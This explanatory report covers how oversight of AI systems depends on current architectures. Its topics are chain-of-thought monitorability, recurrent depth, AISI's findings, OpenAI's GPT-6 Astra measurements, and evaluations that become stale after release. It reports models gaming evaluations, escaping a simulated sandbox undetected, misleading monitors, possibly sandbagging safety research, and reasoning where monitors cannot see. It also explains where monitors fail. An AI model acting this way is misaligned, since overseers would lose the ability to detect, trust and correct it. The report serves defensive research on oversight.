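# Designing Oversight for Future AI Systems Rather Than Current Architectures

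## What present oversight assumes about AI systems

Oversight of AI systems means detecting unwanted behaviour or properties in them. Developers and outside testers audit a model before release, monitor it while people use it, and investigate incidents. Governments set legal rules that determine which models and companies these duties cover. People designed these practices and rules for large language models that reason in written text and whose inner workings stay fixed after release. Developers can change any of these features, so designing oversight for future systems starts with listing what current oversight assumes.

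### How a current model works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's architecture consists of its layers, the way information flows between them, and the way it stores memory. In the usual design, the transformer, information passes through a fixed stack of layers once for each token. This limits how many steps in a row the model can compute before it writes something. To compute for longer, it has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back.

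Training sets a model's weights. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a scoring process rewards some answers over others. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer or act. The developer freezes the weights at release, so conversations with users don't change them. Anything the system carries from one session to the next is normally stored as text, which the software feeds back in. A system capable of continual learning would keep changing after release.

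A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. At first, users obtained it by asking a model to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output, so it deserves limited trust. Developers of reasoning models, by contrast, explicitly train them to reason at length in text before they act or answer, and this text can carry part of the computation. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an overseer who reads it can step in when a concerning intention appears there.

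A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. With a good enough harness, a model can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this development changed the overseer's job. Someone checking an older predictive system judged a single output, such as a risk score. Generative models produced long passages of text or code, often with no single correct answer to compare them with. Agents added a stream of intermediate actions that come too fast for a person to review meaningfully.

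Developers have responded by using AI models to monitor other models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which one frontier model reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic this way, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The review comes about 30 minutes after the work.

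### What a control depends on

Every control, whether a test, monitor, threshold or rule, relies on a signal. A monitor may use the chain of thought, a pre-release test uses a score, and a legal threshold uses a number the developer can calculate. Each signal exists because the system has a certain property, so even a carefully designed control fails if the system loses that property.

Control engineers have known a version of this for decades. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, recall an early result of control theory: controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. When the context shifts, or nothing limits what the system may do, they argue that designing controls against failure becomes impossible. They also note that what an overseer has to understand differs greatly with the system's architecture. (Their own vocabulary is narrower. They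 keep "control" for technical and operational measures in place before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and after-the-fact review. Both depend on properties of the system.)

A speedometer enables oversight by gauging speed more accurately than a driver can by eye. But if it works by counting wheel turns, it will give a false reading once a mechanic fits larger tyres, and the driver may not notice because the needle still moves as before. AI monitors can fail in a similar way. Help Net Security reports that when a developer swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps evaluating it against the old one until somebody updates the rules. Signals can also weaken without disappearing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals that drift over time, emerge only in aggregate, or are scattered across several system components.

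Monitorability is the general term for how well oversight can work on a given system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an observer can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Under this definition, monitorability can fall even if the monitor doesn't change.

### The AI Security Institute's findings

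In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a survey of these dependencies by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. The team examined five sources of oversight signal: model behaviour, chain-of-thought reasoning, internal activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. For each, they asked which properties current methods rely on, how those properties could degrade, and what technical means exist to preserve them. They concluded that the properties current oversight relies on are likely to degrade unless somebody intervenes.

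The five sources differ widely in reliability. Taylor, summarising the work on the forum LessWrong, ranks the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present and describes it as under significant pressure. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight where a harmful act is obviously incriminating. Pre-release audits face evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour to suit. Memory is easy to inspect while systems keep it as text, but would not be if they stored it as vectors (lists of numbers that people can't read directly) or kept updating their weights between sessions.

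White-box methods, which examine a model's internal numerical states, could serve as a backup. The simplest are linear probes, small classifiers that look for a particular pattern in those states, and developers have started to use them in some products. More ambitious techniques remain experimental. Honesty training tries to create a new signal by making models more forthcoming, for instance by having them confess to misconduct. Many of the interviewed experts thought it could become central to oversight with enough effort, but most of this work is at an early stage, and nobody knows how far the honesty would extend beyond the training environment.

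Across these sources the team counted more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade, and judged the likelihood and severity of each for the period before AI research and development is fully automated. The likelihood ratings use the PHIA yardstick, a scale from British intelligence analysis that attaches percentage ranges to words. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem reaches its stated severity in that period. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and the top grade means the pathway would substantially compromise its channel and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are not meant to apply to systems with substantially superhuman abilities.

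The ratings come from interviews with 25 people, which can uncover mechanisms and points of dispute but cannot measure how fast oversight decays. The number of pathways also depends on how finely one divides them. The case for concern rests more on how the risks add up across pathways. If three pathways each had a 55 percent chance of occurring and were independent, the chance that none occurred would be 0.45 cubed, or about 9 percent. They are probably not independent, because a single change, such as a move away from written reasoning, could set off several at once. Dependence of this kind raises the chance that none occurs above 9 percent, but it also raises the chance that several controls fail together.

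The experts disagreed on matters that affect the whole picture:

- Will latent reasoning architectures, in which a model reasons inside its internal states without writing, replace text-based reasoning? If so, one of the strongest current signals disappears, as AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes. One critic, in *What is neuralese?*, already regards a recent step by OpenAI as an intermediate stage on that path.
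- Are monitoring of actions and protocols that block or roll back suspicious ones enough to prevent harm? The more they can do, the less a developer needs strong evidence in advance that the model itself is safe.
- Do misalignment honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, yield meaningful evidence? The answer decides how much current alignment tests can contribute to a decision to release.
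- Does training for oversight carry over to real use, or would a model learn to look honest only while in training?
- How far will models come to work with concepts that humans do not share, and how much would that matter? White-box methods have most at stake here.

Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, calls the present state of oversight "pretty decent". When models deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them through the chain of thought or because the model admits it. Investigators can also usually find a hidden goal if the model has some awareness of it, either by white-box methods or by writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Undesired traits that the model is unaware of are much harder to find. Taylor worries that overseers may be working under unusually easy conditions.

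Seven months later, in December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported evidence that the conditions are changing. In AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the large gap between them bears directly on the assumption that hard thinking has to pass through text.

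The same account covers monitoring of actions alone. Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach. In the most weakly defended version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs. If it refused at the same rate in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, developers would fall back on action monitoring if models' written reasoning stopped being informative, and action monitoring appears to be weakening over the same period.

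### The same dependence in technical and legal controls

*Loss of Oversight* deals with technical methods. Legal instruments also depend on properties of present AI systems, though their drafters often did not state those properties.

| Control | Property relied on | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model needs readable text to solve hard problems, and training has not taught it to disguise that text | Reasoning in internal states, for example through recurrent depth (passing information through the same layers several times before each token); training that rewards harmless-looking text |
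| White-box methods | Internal states correspond to concepts that people recognise, and do so stably enough for a probe to keep working | Concepts with no human counterpart; internal representations that drift during further training |
| Pre-release tests | The tested system is the one people later use, and it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere | Continual learning; a better harness after release; a model that recognises tests and adapts to them |
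| Compute thresholds | More training compute goes with more ability | Cheaper training methods; gains that come from inference compute |
| Legal definitions | The regulated object is a distinct, finished model, and harm starts from a fault inside it | Systems of many interacting agents; models that keep changing; harm from parts that each work correctly |

The evidence supports some rows more firmly than others. There are now measurements for written reasoning, and even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has called the ability to see a model's reasoning this way "fragile" and said that technical and commercial pressures could end it. The worry about non-human concepts is more speculative, and the experts were divided on it.

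### Tying a control to a method, an ability or an outcome

A designer can tie a control to a technical method, a measured ability or an outcome, and this choice largely determines how well the control keeps working as AI systems change.

Some controls depend on how AI systems are built or work, such as a law that covers every model above a set number of FLOP, or a monitor that needs to read a chain of thought. These controls are easy to apply, and anyone with the right records can check them, sometimes before the model has done anything. But they assume a link between method and risk that comes from experience with past systems. Once that link no longer holds, the controls can persist anyway, a problem known as lock-in. Developers then spend effort complying with a rule that has little to do with danger, and a dangerous system built differently may fall outside it.

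Measures of ability survive a change of architecture much better. An evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, might check whether the system can break into a computer network. It might also measure the system's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that it completes at a stated success rate. Both can be defined without reference to layers or tokens. The results do depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* relays AISI's finding that giving models better access to tools, by improving the software around them (the harness), consistently raised results on its cyber tests. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a tester with a poor harness will understate what a determined user can get. Evaluation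 awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds further doubt, because a low score may reflect the model's response to being tested rather than its ability.

Controls tied to outcomes are the most durable and the hardest to work with. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither of the regulations it discusses defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks attribute it to a misaligned model. For a developer's internal use of AI, it proposes defining loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment within the time needed to prevent serious harm. This definition would apply to a system of any architecture. Lawyers would call it technology-neutral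 because it refers to effects or risks and leaves the technical method open.

An inspector checking whether a company has achieved a required outcome would need logs, tests and monitors, each of which relies on some property of the systems in use at the time. Liability, appeals and incident reports all work after the event, and Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent a failure only where some operational control exists to act on its findings. A duty stated as an outcome can also leave it unclear who is responsible for meeting it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Help Net Security, describing an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, reports that no person or team at these companies is publicly named as responsible for this work.

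## Monitoring written reasoning when the architecture changes

Monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on architecture more directly than most other controls do, because it helps only if the important reasoning appears in the text. The structure of the usual transformer forces much of that reasoning into the text, but a developer can weaken this constraint by letting the model compute for longer between tokens.

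### Why long calculations pass through text

A transformer runs its layers in order, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A model with L layers can therefore carry out about L steps in sequence before it produces a token. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but parallel work can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

Transformers also look back at earlier tokens, through a mechanism known as attention, but they can't use it to resume an unfinished calculation where it left off. While processing a new token, a layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that information from a high layer can reach a lower one only through text. The model picks a token at the top of the stack, and that token enters at the bottom on the next run. A long calculation therefore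 has to proceed in pieces of at most L steps, with an intermediate result written out between them.

As a toy example, suppose a task needs 1,200 steps in strict sequence and a model has 100 layers, each of which does exactly one step. One run through the layers covers 100 steps, so the task takes 12 runs, and the model has to pass its working through text 11 times. Now suppose the developer uses recurrent depth and sends information through the same layers r times before each token. For a task of S steps and a model with L layers, the minimum number of passes through text is S / (L × r), rounded up, minus one.

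| Times through the layers per token | Steps per token | Runs needed | Passes through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1 | 0 |

Real layers don't each do exactly one step, and many problems have shortcuts, so nobody can calculate how much text a real model needs from its layer count. But in the formula, the need for text shrinks gradually as depth grows, and 200 ordinary layers are equivalent to 100 layers used twice. So a developer can also reduce the need for text by building a deeper model, without a new kind of architecture.

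Recurrent depth makes extra depth cheaper to run. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model that loops 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to use more computation per token and less text.

### Necessity and habit

The serial-depth argument is the basis of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere. The paper distinguishes two reasons a model's reasoning might be visible. The model can't finish some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to write even though it could manage without. The first reason is a much better foundation for oversight, because a tendency to write can change with the next round of training.

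The case for monitoring written reasoning relies on the externalised reasoning property, which combines two claims. The first is that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and the second is that by default people can understand what it writes. Only the first claim follows from the architecture. The second is an observation about language models, which learn from human text and mostly keep using words as people do. A model could in principle give its tokens quite different meanings and still work within the transformer's depth limit.

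Even when a task requires written reasoning, the part that would alarm an overseer may not need to be written. A system might write out a long, innocent-looking calculation and reach a harmful decision in the few steps that fit inside a single run. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all. It describes this as likely for harms that involve planning ahead, but predicts exceptions as people give AI systems more high-stakes tasks. As models handle more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

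They called the opportunity "fragile" and described four ways to lose it:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results gives a model no particular reason to keep its reasoning legible, so the text may drift away from ordinary English as developers scale this training up.
- Developers may reward the reasoning itself for being short, tidy or inoffensive, which could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.
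- Training that makes final answers look good may also affect the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may reason in internal states and need no text.

A developer could avoid the fourth and still lose the signal through any of the others. The paper therefore recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports released with new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier saved version. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning should record that decision in the system card.

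### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The score therefore depends on both the monitor and the model it observes, and can rise if the monitor is more capable or the model writes more plainly.

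The evaluations use three types of test. In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a feature of the result that the experimenters can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats its scoring system.

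OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance with g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), which is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of true cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. OpenAI has since released most of the datasets and the code for this score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so outsiders can run the tests on models whose reasoning they can read.

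In the first results, most frontier reasoning models were quite monitorable, and in almost every setting a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline and some improvement early on. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

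To study model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same reinforcement learning data, and compared them at matched levels of ability in science, mathematics and programming. Where a developer might run a large model at low reasoning effort, a smaller one at high effort could reach comparable ability and be easier to monitor. The smaller model has to write much more to get there, and OpenAI calls the extra inference compute a monitorability tax. (It uses the same phrase for the slight loss of ability that may come with the switch.)

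The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait. Still, a developer who wants readable reasoning can estimate the tax and decide whether to accept it. Recurrent depth moves a developer in the opposite direction, towards more computation per token and fewer tokens to read.

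Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. Monitorability improved, especially where the model had written little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and a monitor that saw only the model's reply gained less. So follow-up questions can make written reasoning more useful for monitoring, but they can't replace it.

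### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes two reactions to the report. "Neuralese" is researchers' word for latent reasoning that people can't reliably read. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with an expletive. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was accurate, this might be the biggest setback AI safety had yet suffered.

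Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. He said the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny the use of recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same post.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is a long way from a system that can do without text. Doubling the depth in the toy example still leaves five of the eleven passes through text. But a comparison with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be more useful than the one with GPT-4. Depth is also only a feature of the design, and overseers need to know how much the model can do within that depth.

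Some critics thought a company should never give up any monitorability for performance, because once one developer does so, others may follow. Understanding AI describes a related worry that if a little looping makes models smarter and cheaper, later models will use more of it. Both objections depend on predictions about competition between companies, so no depth figure could answer them, and they could be right even if Astra is perfectly monitorable today.

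OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that chain-of-thought monitoring was OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

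Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 position paper. Korbak and Balesni said they had been pressing OpenAI over the loss of monitorability, and Korbak believed he was dismissed for this. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account, and the public statements don't settle the matter.

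### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. In the basic comparison, the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw the model's reasoning alone, its actions and outputs alone, or all three. The models were not instructed to hide anything in these tests.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Most of the decline came from short chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Some were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote far less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

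Brevity is only part of the problem, so a developer can't solve it just by making the model write more. In two environments, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when the researchers compared texts of equal length. One involved destructive actions. The other used health questions, and Astra's answers shifted when the researchers added a patient's opinion. But its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so the monitor had trouble seeing the opinion's influence.

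A monitor given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In two environments the gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often included an acknowledgment of what had influenced them. Elsewhere the gain came largely from quirks of the test, and one apparent advantage depended on only two cases that the monitor had missed in Sol. When the monitor was given everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, it still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

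How much this matters depends on the harm. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for a monitor to catch without any reasoning text. Subtler failures are much harder to detect from actions alone. If a model does poor safety research, the result looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or deliberately held back, and the written reasoning is one of the few places where the difference might appear.

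OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol in its alignment evaluations, and that a model's alignment is the main protection against this kind of harm, with monitoring as an additional layer. But the two kinds of evidence aren't independent, because developers use the chain of thought to interpret alignment tests, for example to see whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. When the reasoning becomes less informative, a good test result also becomes harder to interpret.

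### How far Astra gets without text

One way to test the serial-depth argument is to stop a model from writing any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can still solve. AISI did this with competition mathematics before Astra's release. The system card gives time horizons, at a 50 percent success rate, of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, so Astra's is more than eight times as long. AISI later reported a similar gap, with about 40 minutes for Astra and about 6 for earlier models. AISI cautioned that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

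*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an independent analysis on LessWrong, ran into a different difficulty because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of its 37 benchmarks. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve to success rates across tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate falls to half. If a model succeeds at almost every task, the data barely constrain that length. The first fit for short-answer tasks gave 150 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 13 minutes to beyond the longest tasks in the set.

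The analysts then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the older GPT-5.5. One commenter objected that the imaginary failures had largely determined the upper end of the range, and that Astra might well succeed at about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, only a probable lower limit of 8 minutes. The objection seems right about the upper end of the range, but the evidence for a large increase doesn't depend on that end, because Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

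The gains were uneven. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 1 percent to 55 percent. On sudoku it rose from 25 percent to 31 percent. The test closest to the toy example uses chained lookups, where each lookup needs the result of the one before. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent of these right, and Astra got all of them right, including chains of ten, the longest in the test. A single horizon in minutes doesn't show this variation, so an overseer concerned about a specific kind of harm needs a test of the abilities that harm requires.

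When the analysts added a plain count from 1 to 500 after a question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 77 percent. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, without adding layers. So some of what a model can do without written reasoning comes from something other than serial depth, and limiting depth alone wouldn't fully restrict it.

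People disagree about how dangerous a horizon of this size is. Some commenters on the analysis thought that even a few minutes of hidden planning was worrying, particularly since a model working on a long task can do it repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning if companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. The serial-depth argument partly supports the second view. Repeated short calculations don't add up to one long one unless the model carries results forward, and a standard transformer eventually has to do that through text, though people reading the text might not recognise those results as part of a plan.

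### Why monitorability fell

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives OpenAI's explanation for this, which lists three causes. None is architectural, although the timing might suggest recurrent depth. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary around unsupervised reasoning has blurred. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write nothing.

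The system card addresses architecture on the narrower question of controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed to. OpenAI measures this because a controllable model's written reasoning is less trustworthy. Astra was much more controllable than Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the difference, and fairly confident that training involved no significant direct grading of the reasoning. It doesn't make the same claim about architecture for Astra's shorter reasoning or its greater ability to work without text. It also reports that controllability is correlated with the ability to work without text, which extra depth would be expected to improve. So architecture may still have contributed to the overall decline. Understanding AI also takes this middle view, that smarter models may naturally write less and looping seems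 to add to the effect.

The effect of reinforcement learning is just as hard to assess. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from earlier in 2026, found low controllability in all 13 models it tested. In a small open model, controllability fell during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but added that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. A developer who had treated the earlier pattern as a rule would have expected more of this training to make Astra's reasoning more trustworthy.

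Of the possible causes, pretraining has the most consistent evidence. OpenAI's experiment with a family of models had already suggested that a larger model writing little is harder to monitor than a smaller one writing a lot. OpenAI's explanation was that a larger model does more computation for each token, which leaves more room for reasoning that it doesn't write down. But Astra differed from Sol in several ways at once, so a developer who wants to separate the causes has to train models that differ in only one of those ways.

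If recurrent depth caused most of the decline in monitorability, developers could reverse much of it by giving up recurrent depth, either individually or by agreement. If general improvement in pretraining was the main cause, giving up recurrent depth would at best slow the decline, and every developer that builds more capable models should expect a similar decline.

The decline has not reversed so far. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes mislead monitors when instructed to, and its system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports a further increase in some tests. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers help with AI research. In such research, a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake,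 so overseers have a growing need for evidence about a model's reasons, even as written reasoning, the best source of that evidence, becomes less reliable.

### Requirements that don't depend on text

A rule that a monitor must read every chain of thought would be easy to check, but a developer could comply with it using a model whose chains of thought were empty. OpenAI's definition of monitorability suggests a better rule, because it concerns what a monitor can predict, whatever evidence the monitor uses. A developer might have to show that its monitoring catches a stated share of a given kind of misbehaviour at a stated false-alarm rate, and to repeat the test for each new model. The evidence could come from text, actions, answers to follow-up questions or, if white-box methods become good enough, internal states. OpenAI notes that its evaluations could also assess monitors that use a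 model's internals.

Such a requirement would still apply after a change of architecture, but it would have the same weaknesses as the tests. Each evaluation covers one aspect of reasoning, and results from an artificial setting may not carry over to real use. Scores also become less certain as models behave better, because the monitor has fewer cases of misbehavior to catch. OpenAI already leaves out results for outcome tests with fewer than three positive cases. Neutral tests, such as asking which theorem a model used, avoid this shortage, but nobody yet knows how well they predict a monitor's performance on real misconduct.

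A test of what the model can do without writing would complement the monitor's score. It indicates which tasks the model still needs to reason through in writing, and which it might write out only from habit. If a harmful task takes a skilled person several hours, and without writing the model can only do similar work that takes a person a few minutes, some of its reasoning should appear in text. If that limit rises to hours, a blank or harmless-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model isn't working on the task. The test also detects improvements from any cause, so the overseer needn't know whether the developer used looping, more layers or better training.

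Neither measurement has any effect unless someone decides in advance what to do about a bad result. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it gave no figure for the limit when it made this commitment. Without a figure, each model can be slightly harder to monitor than the last, and no release will clearly exceed the limit.

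Outside overseers have the more basic problem of getting the text at all. They often receive only a summary of a model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra through the interface OpenAI gives to users, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had intended to use those summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations.

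## Evaluating systems that change after the evaluation

A rule requiring developers to repeat a test on each new model works only if people can tell when a model is new. They usually can today, because each release has its own version name and fixed weights. But some systems now change in important ways between releases, and at least one company can release new weights several times a day.

### What the freeze contributes

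Most pre-release testing assumes that a model is trained, frozen, evaluated, and then released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freeze is easy to overlook. But it ensures that AISI's report on a finished model applies to what users get. The report remains valid until the next update, when evaluators can test the model again.

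*In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside organisation's approval. All of these apply to one particular set of weights. The paper therefore argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Freezing the model also helps investigators, who can run the same model again after an incident. If the model had kept learning, the cause might lie in its original training, in something it learned later, or in both.

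But the freeze covers only the weights. A system's harness and memory can change while its weights stay the same.

### New tools around fixed weights

Suppose a developer tests how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, then gives it a better code-search tool six months later. The system may complete tasks it failed in the test, as AISI's cyber results would suggest.

Successes remain informative for longer than failures. If a model broke into a test network with the old harness, someone who restores that harness should be able to repeat the result, so it's still a lower limit on the model's ability. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with those tools and that amount of effort. Decisions to release a model often rely on failures, such as a finding that it couldn't give meaningful help with a weapon. Results from tests without any tools stay valid longer. For example,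 a model's ability to solve hard problems without writing anything down depends on its weights, so a new tool doesn't change the result.

Evidence about behaviour can also go out of date. If a model could only suggest commands during a test, its good conduct there doesn't establish what it would do with permission to run them. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), developers also need to reassess their safeguards when the model, tools or environment changes, because they designed them around the abilities they had assessed and the conditions they expected. Lu also notes that an agent may write code partway through a task to use as a tool in its next attempt. A list of approved tools therefore doesn't fully describe what the system can use.

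### Stored memory

Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, has a feature called "active memory". According to Meta, it can carry what matters to a user across conversations and retrieve the relevant details (Engadget, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it could carry information across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*).

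If evaluators test a system with an empty memory, the result shows how it responds to a new user. It is weaker evidence of how the system will respond after collecting notes for six months, some of which may record that the user is a security professional with a good reason to ask about attacks. When the notes are text, an overseer can read them, delete the harmful ones, or copy them into a test system and repeat the evaluation. Lu adds that saved instructions and shared memory can affect other agents after the original run ends, so evaluators should review them before restarting.

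Storing memory as vectors would remove some of these options. An overseer could still erase the whole store or test a copy, but couldn't easily find the entry that caused a problem. Taylor recommends that developers preserve text-based memory where possible. Overseers of a product like Meta's therefore need to know the storage format as well as how long the memory lasts.

Some experimental designs make the boundary between memory and weights less clear. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, a Google research prototype with memory blocks that adjust at different rates. Fast-changing parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and deep layers remain mostly fixed. Google reported that Hope predicted unseen text better than a standard transformer, as measured by perplexity. Asking whether the weights have changed since the evaluation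 is too crude for a system like this. A longer-lasting rule would require the developer to state which parts can change, how fast, and whether the changes persist between sessions.

### Continual learning

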